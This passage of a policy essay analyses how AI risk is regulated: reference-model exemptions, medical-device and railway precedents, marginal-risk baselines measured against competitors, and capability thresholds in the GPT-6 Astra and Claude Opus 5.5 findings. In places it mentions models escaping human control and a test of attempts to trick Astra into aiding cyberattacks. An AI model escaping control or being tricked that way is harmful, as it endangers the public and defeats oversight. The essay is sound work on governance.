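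An April redline of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the exemption from "positive safety determination" to "limited duty exemption". The developer itself made the determination before training began. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that the text the state Senate passed in May required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports an amendment that required only "reasonable assurance".

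An early text reportedly also let a developer obtain the exemption by comparing a new model with one that already had it. The new model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. Because the rule required lower scores rather than roughly equal ones, a chain of exemptions couldn't have raised the scores as in the table above.

But if the first developer had wrongly predicted that its model would be harmless, the developer of any weaker model could have relied on that prediction to claim the exemption, though nobody had fully assessed any of these models. A model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The EU's Code avoids most of this problem by requiring an assessment of the finished reference model, unless that model predates the Code.

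A committee of the California State Assembly proposed removing the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047* objects that its removal made the bill more costly without improving safety. This objection is fair for large models that are plainly harmless, but less persuasive for models near the frontier, because a developer can't reliably predict their abilities before training. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the governor vetoed the final bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered.

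### The record of medical devices

The United States has used a similar rule for medical devices since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes this as showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. More than 3,000 devices a year reach the market this way, according to RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory affairs.

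A device that the FDA has cleared by this procedure can become the predicate for the next one, which makes long chains common. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the chains behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of those devices originated from devices without AI in the first generation. In radiology especially, the software's task often changed from one device to the next.

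Newer clearances look much the same. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 went through 510(k), and 155 had an identifiable primary predicate. Those 155 relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which didn't use AI.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in clinical function between 98 computer-assisted detection devices and the predicates their makers had claimed. Such differences could easily build up through steps that each seemed reasonable. A program that measures something in a scan resembles one that highlights it, which in turn resembles one that moves the most urgent scans to the front of the queue. But an error in the third program could delay a patient's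 treatment, while an error in the first could not.

Changes of function don't prove that anyone suffered harm, and the 2023 study found that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components. According to MedTech Dive, a later study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The vast majority of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, which 510(k) generally doesn't require for these products.

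### When the predicate itself was unsafe

The clearest warning is that many devices with serious recalls had predicates with serious recalls too. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of these devices (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

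The study also examined 265 newer devices for which 104 of the original devices had served as predicates. Devices that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have one themselves later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, published at the same time, covered a broader sample of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. It counted both Class I and the less serious Class II recalls, and 11.4% of the devices had one by the end of 2020. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3-percentage-point increase in the probability of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). Only 0.8% of the devices cited such predicates, and 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 44% in the first study is much higher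 because that study began with devices that had already failed.

Neither result proves that a bad predicate causes a bad successor. An infusion pump is riskier than a thermometer, so both the pump and its predicate are more likely to be recalled. Matching reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Still, a sixfold difference is large, and a manufacturer that copies a design may also copy its faults.

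By law, a device that the FDA removes from the market can no longer serve as a predicate, but one that its manufacturer withdraws still can. Harlan Krumholz, one of the researchers behind the study of recalled predicates, explained this to the Yale Daily News (2023). The EU's Code is stricter, because reasonable grounds to doubt a reference model are enough to disqualify it, whoever withdrew it, and its loss of status also affects the models that relied on it.

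Defenders of 510(k) can point to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which compared cleared devices with those that went through premarket approval, a much fuller review. Within nine years, 12.6% of the cleared devices had a recall, against 32.0% of the approved ones. The low rate among cleared devices shows that a system based on resemblance can work tolerably well for ordinary devices, though not that it is safer than full review, since the FDA generally reserves full approval for riskier products.

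Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review of an AI device took 151 days, compared with 372 days under the route for devices without a suitable predicate. The faster review gives manufacturers an incentive to describe a new kind of product as a variation on an old one. AI developers would have the same incentive under any generous exemption.

### The railway principle

European railways offer a more demanding model. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new system to be, on the whole, at least as good as an equivalent existing one. The EU's common method for assessing railway changes allows three options, which Castellani (2017) lists in training material from the French railway company SNCF: comparison with a similar system, use of recognised codes of practice, and an explicit estimate of the frequency and severity of accidents. Global Railway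 Review explains that a company must make that estimate where neither a code nor a comparison is adequate.

The EU regulation behind the method also restricts the choice of reference system. The system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must be similar to those of the new system. A railway can't justify a new signalling system by pointing to an old one that regulators would now reject. The EU's AI Code would be stronger with the same rule for models that predate it, so that a company could use one as a reference only if that model would pass the Code's assessment now.

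The word *globalement* is a bad fit for AI, though, because it suggests that a new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. That makes sense for a railway where all the hazards threaten the same passengers and engineers can add up the expected deaths. But if a language model gives more help with nerve agents, safer medical advice doesn't make up for it. Appendix 2 rightly prevents this kind of offsetting by considering each risk separately.

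### Differences between devices and general-purpose models

A medical device has a stated use, and the FDA can ask whether a new device shares it. Stated uses did not stop the drift in radiology, but they let researchers see that a task had changed. A general-purpose model has no single use to compare, so similarity has to be judged across thousands of possible tasks, including some that nobody has thought of. Two models that seem alike could therefore differ in an ability that matters for safety.

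Devices also spend longer on the market than AI models do before newer products are compared with them. In the study of 35,176 clearances, the newest predicate a device cited was on average 3.6 years old, and the oldest 7.4. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. AI companies often replace a model within a year, so the successor may arrive before anyone has learned much from the earlier model's use.

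Even several years without an incident can't establish that a reference model is safe with respect to the worst harms. Faulty pumps injure patients one at a time, so investigators can notice a pattern, but a single attack with a pathogen could be a catastrophe. If a model causes no such event in n years, and the underlying rate is constant, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n per year. After two years, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5 catastrophes a year. Before any other model is exempted for being as safe as the reference model, the reference model's developer needs evidence about what it can do, and the regulator needs a limit on how much danger is acceptable.

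## Measuring added risk against a baseline

The EU's Code compares a new model with an earlier one whose risks its developer has, in most cases, judged acceptable. In their own safety policies, AI companies also make a looser kind of comparison, with a situation that doesn't have to be safe. They estimate marginal risk by comparing the situations with and without the model:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

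Measuring only the risk a model adds makes sense up to a point. A chatbot that repeats what any library holds does little extra harm, and a rule that blamed it for everything readers might do with that information would restrict it needlessly. But the baseline "without the model" could be a world with no AI or a world full of rival models that are nearly as dangerous, so a developer that is free to choose the baseline can often determine the result.

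### One model and five baselines

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Merlin, and its policy lets a new model add no more than 5 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. The company asks people with little training to break into a simulated hospital network. With Merlin's help, 18% succeed. Other groups try the same exercise with other tools.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Added by Merlin | Within the limit? |
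|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 14 points | No |
| AI tools of 2023 | 6% | 12 points | No |
| The company's previous model | 15% | 3 points | Yes |
| The best open-weight model | 17% | 1 point | Yes |
| A competitor's model with weak safeguards | 18% | 0 points | Yes |

The company has to hold Merlin back or protect it better under either of the first two baselines, but can release it as it is under the other three. The third baseline is perverse because Merlin passes more easily the more dangerous the company's last release was.

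A no-AI baseline is today's world with the AI removed. A baseline set at a past year, such as 2023, also removes everything else that has changed since. If hospitals have replaced insecure software since 2023, for example, their systems were easier to break into then for reasons unrelated to AI. The Frontier Model Forum similarly objects that fixed historical standards ignore how threats change over time, sometimes independently of AI.

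*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds human performance on the same task as another possible baseline. This baseline shows how a model compares with a skilled person, but not how much the model helps an unskilled one.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, as an exception because there is no baseline risk without AI to subtract. All of the risk is therefore added risk when the baseline is a world without AI, but a company that used its competitors' models as the baseline could still subtract the chance that one of those models would escape first.

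### Ratios and absolute amounts

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but they want the increase stated in absolute terms. They point out that if deaths rise by 5%, this matters far more when the cause is heart attacks than when it is sharks. If heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill two, a 5% increase means 5,000 more heart attack deaths a year, but only one more shark attack death every ten years.

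This weakens one of the main arguments for marginal risk, which is that developers can estimate it more easily than total risk. Williams and colleagues accept that argument, since catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to work from. The multiplication that Anterola and colleagues use to estimate harm shows how far it holds. For n attempts a year, each with a chance p of success and a loss h if it succeeds:

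expected loss = n × p × h

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and each success causes a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A model that raises the chance of success to 6% increases the expected loss by 20%, to $12 million. A developer can get the 20% from an exercise like Merlin's without knowing the number of attempts (n) or the loss per success (h), as long as the model leaves both unchanged. The extra $2 million depends on both, so if criminals actually make 10,000 attempts, the same model adds $20 million.

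A developer can easily measure a ratio, but Koessler and colleagues need the amount of added risk, and estimating that takes much of the information needed to estimate total risk. A model may also increase the number of attempts, n, by making them cheaper, which an exercise with a fixed number of volunteers can't detect.

Some researchers do try to estimate the whole chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with the risk without language models, estimated from base rates (how often such events have happened), incident reports and case studies. At least one specialist reviews each scenario in full. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several types of cybercrime. In one scenario, criminals enter a small company's systems through a flaw in public-facing software, then hold its data to ransom. A Bayesian network, in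 which the probability of each event depends on earlier ones, gives the risk when attackers get no significant benefit from AI. The modellers then adjust the estimates, assuming that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. That probably overstates the added risk today, since some criminals won't use AI at all, but for a safety threshold an overestimate is better than an underestimate.

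### A trial with 153 novices

There is no comparable record of amateurs making viruses, so researchers have had to create a baseline in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 76 participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

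The tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, such as keeping human cells healthy through three successive transfers, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

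The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). At face value, the models' marginal risk was slightly below zero, but nine successes are too few to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling. In absolute terms, the interval runs from a success rate roughly 9 percentage points lower with the models to one 6 points higher.

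Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

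The trial tested whether novices working alone could acquire practical skills. An attacker would also have to obtain restricted materials, avoid detection and perhaps recruit helpers, and a trained biologist might benefit more from the same models. The models tested are more than a year old, and their successors are considerably more capable. A developer can't use the result as evidence that a model released in late 2026 adds little risk.

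Even so, the trial shows how hard it is to apply a numerical limit to a measured baseline. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say an evaluator can check whether the average estimate is below the limit or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. With Merlin's limit of 5 points, the mid-2025 models pass on the average, at −1.4 points, but fail on the upper end, at about +6. When the interval includes the limit, Raman and colleagues recommend more work with a larger sample. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

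### Twenty steps of 5%

Hong and colleagues used a group without language models as their baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call a baseline without modern AI systems a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

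Small steps add up here as they do in a chain of reference models, but they also compound, and every developer contributes to them. Suppose that the risk starts at 100 expected deaths a year, and that each release may add 5% to the level after the last one. After n releases, the risk is

R(n) = 100 × 1.05^n

| Releases | Expected deaths a year | Within a cap of 25% above the start? |
|---|---|---|
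| 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 1 | 105 | Yes |
| 4 | 122 | Yes |
| 5 | 128 | No |
| 10 | 163 | No |
| 20 | 265 | No |

After 20 releases, the risk is 2.65 times its starting level, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. A cap of 25% above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release.

Six companies that each release three models a year would reach twenty releases in a little over 13 months. A limit on how much risk the whole industry can add each year would prevent risk from building up this quickly, but a regulator would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

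Steps this small would also be hard to detect. A 5% increase from a baseline of 6.6% is a third of a percentage point, and by the same calculation as before, a trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. If the success rate rose in proportion to the risk over all 20 releases, it would reach 17.5%, which a trial with about 110 people in each group could detect. A fixed baseline therefore makes the comparison easier to carry out as well as harder to evade.

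Ziosi and colleagues attribute part of the danger to the lack of a shared baseline among developers. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be prepared to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out because no single developer controls the total risk.

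### Competitors' models in company policies

Williams and colleagues reviewed the 13 safety policies that AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six of the policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. The table summarizes the wording at that time.

| Company | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes one of its capability thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards. |
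| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards. |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security levels for a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
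| Microsoft | It considers how much a model helps beyond available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considers how much a model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic widened its exception considerably in October 2024. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was going to pass a threshold without equivalent ones and so pose a serious risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. It rewrote the policy again in February 2026.

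According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 to assess a model's risk before safeguards, and considered competitors only when deciding which safeguards to require. A model like Merlin could therefore fail the comparison with 2023 and still be released with weaker safeguards because of the comparison with competitors. A fixed baseline doesn't limit the final risk if the developer can switch to a moving one when choosing safeguards.

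OpenAI's April 2025 clause has the strictest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but the standard for its safeguards is still relative to the competitor's, which may be very weak.

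Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which would let a group carry out an attack. Read literally, Meta's definition makes neither model critical, because the group would use one if it didn't have the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

### The case for looking at competitors

The companies' basic argument is a good one. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing it prevents little harm, while safeguards take time and money and can block legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed historical standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to keep to it without common industry standards. Customers might then move to the less careful companies, which would leave the public no safer.

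The argument for measuring added risk against a baseline is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can check what they do and their release can't be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk minimal if a new open model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it observes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison on release day misses later changes, since other developers can fine-tune an open model and weaken its protections further. It therefore recommends explicit triggers for re-evaluating the added risk.

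### What a company would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards has to show that the other model has crossed the capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Assessing a model's capabilities is difficult even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a competitor's model, a company might have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Working together on evaluations, as companies have occasionally done, would help.

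Judging a competitor's safeguards is even harder. Companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer has done to protect it. Different techniques can also be equally protective. Companies appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's reliably.

A company that overestimates how capable a competitor's model is, or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, has a reason to spend less on its own safeguards. Commercial pressure makes both errors more likely, and the policies that Williams and colleagues reviewed don't explain how the companies would guard against them.

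Counting models that competitors have not yet released in the baseline makes this worse. Anthropic's clause did so by including a developer "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two companies could each lower their safeguards because they expect the other to, which would make both predictions correct.

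### When total risk stays level

Even with perfect information, matching a careless competitor leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three: attackers must know about the competitor's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

The first two conditions are questionable. Suppose that 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty would find and use the competitor's permissive model, and the other 40 would try only a better-known model that refuses to help. If the developer of the better-known model removes its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 60 to 100. Because the two models are equally capable, a capability test would show no added risk.

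Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw in a network and another at writing the software to exploit it.

A baseline set by competitors' models is a poor fit for accidents, because accidents don't depend on an attacker's choice between models. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use such chatbots. A second company that lowers its standards endangers customers who would otherwise have been safer.

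The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If one carelessly developed model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and a second has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact unpredictably or exchange code, so the danger could more than double.

How well a fixed baseline limits total risk depends on how the risks from different models combine. If attackers simply use the most helpful model, a limit on the risk each model may add to the 2023 level also limits the total added risk. But accident risks can add up across models, so 20 models could each stay within the limit and together exceed it many times over.

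### Risk that no developer counts as its own

When risks are high, marginal risk can make most of the danger disappear from everyone's accounts. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 60% chance of causing the same irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − 0.4^3 = 93.6%

With only two developers, the chance of at least one failure would be 84% rather than 93.6%. Each of the three developers can therefore correctly say that its own project adds 9.6 percentage points. Those shares total 28.8 points, which leaves 64.8 points that no developer has counted. If the developers use similar methods, their failures will tend to coincide, and each one's added share will be even smaller.

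Marginal risk is most misleading when the risks are large, which is when a threshold matters most. The distortion nearly vanishes when they are small. If each of three developers had a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and their marginal risks would add up to almost all of it.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some jurisdictions hold all of them liable anyway. By the same reasoning, an AI company that recognises a risk and then weakens its safeguards because of a competitor may be in a worse legal position than before, since it can no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable.

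Other industries offer little support for the practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had killed more people. The railway principle GAMAB compares a new system with existing ones, but only those whose safety is already accepted. The closest precedent Williams and colleagues mention is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a common virus may add relatively little risk. But unlike AI companies, those laboratories work under strict oversight.

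### Models that nobody can recall

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other language models can be useful, but not as the only test. Because more models appear every year, they expect such a baseline to let total risk grow exponentially. They consider it especially bad policy to judge a new open-weight model by how much risk it adds beyond the developer's last one. As under the American export rule, an open release raises the baseline permanently, whereas a company can withdraw a dangerous closed model within hours.

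One more copy of a freely available ability may do little harm, but the first open model with a dangerous ability does nearly all the damage and makes its successors look harmless. The burden of proof should therefore be heaviest for that first release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes something close to this, with the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for any open release that exceeds the best closed models. But an open model can be the first to offer a dangerous ability openly without exceeding the best closed models. If closed models have had the ability for a year behind good safeguards, no one can control its use once an open model matches them.

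Raman and colleagues favour studies that measure what people can do with and without AI assistance, as Hong and colleagues did, because these give a stable comparison. They think a small increase should prompt a closer search for other dangerous abilities and more investment in safeguards. They would not treat every detectable increase as intolerable, since a large enough study can detect effects too small to matter, and such a strict rule would discourage developers from looking for them.

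Someone still has to decide how large an increase is too large. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 company policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. An explicit, published limit would at least make the weakening visible, because a company would have to change the figure.

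## Absolute standards for what a system can do

Most limits in company policies are capability thresholds. To set one, a developer has to work back from a harm it fears to an ability it can test for.

### From a scenario to a safeguard

Suppose a government fears that criminals will use an AI model to shut down a city's water supply. To turn this fear into a threshold, the government has to work out what stops criminals from doing so today. Perhaps many people would like to extort money from a water company, but few know how to get from its office computers into the machines that run the pumps. The threshold would then be the model's ability to get into those machines from the office computers without a skilled human.

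A test could give the model 40 attempts on replicas of real water companies' networks, with ordinary hacking tools and no human help. If the government considers a success rate of 50% too dangerous, it should act before the model reaches 20 successes. A model that succeeds eight times may have been unlucky, and by a standard calculation its true rate could be as high as 35%. Criminals might also get more out of the model than the testers did. If better tools raised the success rate by half, 35% would become 52%. The same calculation gives only 48% for seven successes, so the safeguards should start at eight, a success rate of 20%. The gap between that rate and 50% is the safety margin.

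The government must also decide in advance what happens if a system reaches eight successes. The developer might have to protect the model's parameters better, train the model to refuse such requests, monitor its use, and give full access only to people who defend networks.

A developer can also build in a safety margin by acting before it has confirmed that a model meets a threshold. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its safety policy. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It tightened its controls on Astra at that point, more than three weeks before concluding that the model had reached that level.

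### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold leaves out how many people would misuse the ability and how much damage they would do. A risk threshold covers both, because it is the probability and severity of harm that someone is willing to tolerate.

In the water example, suppose the government will accept at most one shutdown every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If criminals make n attempts a year with the model's help and each succeeds with probability p, the limit on p is

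p ≤ 0.1 / n

If one group tries every five years, n is 0.2 and the limit is 50%, the figure used above. If two groups try every year, n is 2 and the limit is 5%. Safeguards that stop nine in ten of those groups would return n to 0.2 and the limit to 50%.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first define the risk it will tolerate, then model the pathways that lead to harm, and then identify the ability at which the risk would become too high. They recommend relying mainly on that capability threshold when deciding about a model, because a company can test an ability more reliably than it can estimate a risk. In the formula, the company can measure p in a test, but n is largely a guess, and a tenfold error in n moves the limit tenfold.

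Starting from risk is useful even when the numbers are rough. A company can express the dangers of cyberattacks and pathogens in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it is less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other. It also has to commit to a limit before it has a finished product, which would give it a strong motive to call the risk acceptable. A company that can't change the limit may still produce a conveniently low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits.

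The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds as a possible compromise. The developer names an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could lead to it, then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of them. This ties the threshold to a specific harm without requiring the developer to estimate its probability. But whether a model "uniquely" enables a scenario depends partly on what competitors' models can do, so the test has the same problems as Meta's definition of a critical model.

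### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines the Critical level for cyberattacks mainly in terms of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and turn them into working attacks.
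- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The lower level, High, covers working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Part of the evidence was ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had met some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead.

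OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts separately tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

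This evidence fits the condition about zero-days better than the one about planning a whole attack, but one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. Another internal test broadens the evidence somewhat, since Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and Sol into only one. All but one of the flaws in that test were zero-days, though OpenAI doesn't depend on the targets as its main defences. Someone still had to judge how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI chose the stricter treatment.

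The finding required safeguards against malicious users and against harmful actions that the model might take on its own. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra, monitored every internal use in which the model operated tools, and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, so other safeguards have to stop the rest. OpenAI judged that these measures would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and began the release on 3 September. It had used a capability threshold to decide that Astra needed safeguards, but it relied on an unquantified judgement of risk to decide that they were enough.

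OpenAI also rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons, a level for systems that can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and based the thresholds on scientists' performance.

| Test | Threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
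| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A model reaches the Critical level for biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level. For example, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.6 when predicting how well variants of a virus's outer shell would assemble. Even a version that refuses fewer requests scored only 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75 when ranking how easily bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals. The thresholds on three of the tests rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI admits they were difficult to set.

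### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It describes the people who would benefit from CB-1 capabilities as having a basic technical background. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The evidence on whether Opus 5.5 reaches the CB-2 threshold is largely a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also didn't improve on several weaknesses that had led the company to place Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models. Outside evaluators, including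 METR, tested the model before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Using Mythos 5.1 in this way saves work, but any mistake in assessing that model carries over to Opus 5.5. If Anthropic repeats the comparison with each new model, small differences can add up, as they can in a chain of medical devices. But the standard itself is still fixed. If Mythos 5.1 turned out to be able to replace a leading weapons expert, both models would have to move up to CB-2, whatever competitors had released by then.

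The company that writes a standard can still change it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the two versions could give different results. A model that doubled a competent team's speed but couldn't replace its best scientist might meet only the old description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons and another for the automation of AI research.

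### What rivals and designers can't change

Both companies' findings would still hold if a competitor released a stronger model. Under OpenAI's wording, Astra stays Critical even if many other models surpass it, and every later model that can do the same things is also Critical.

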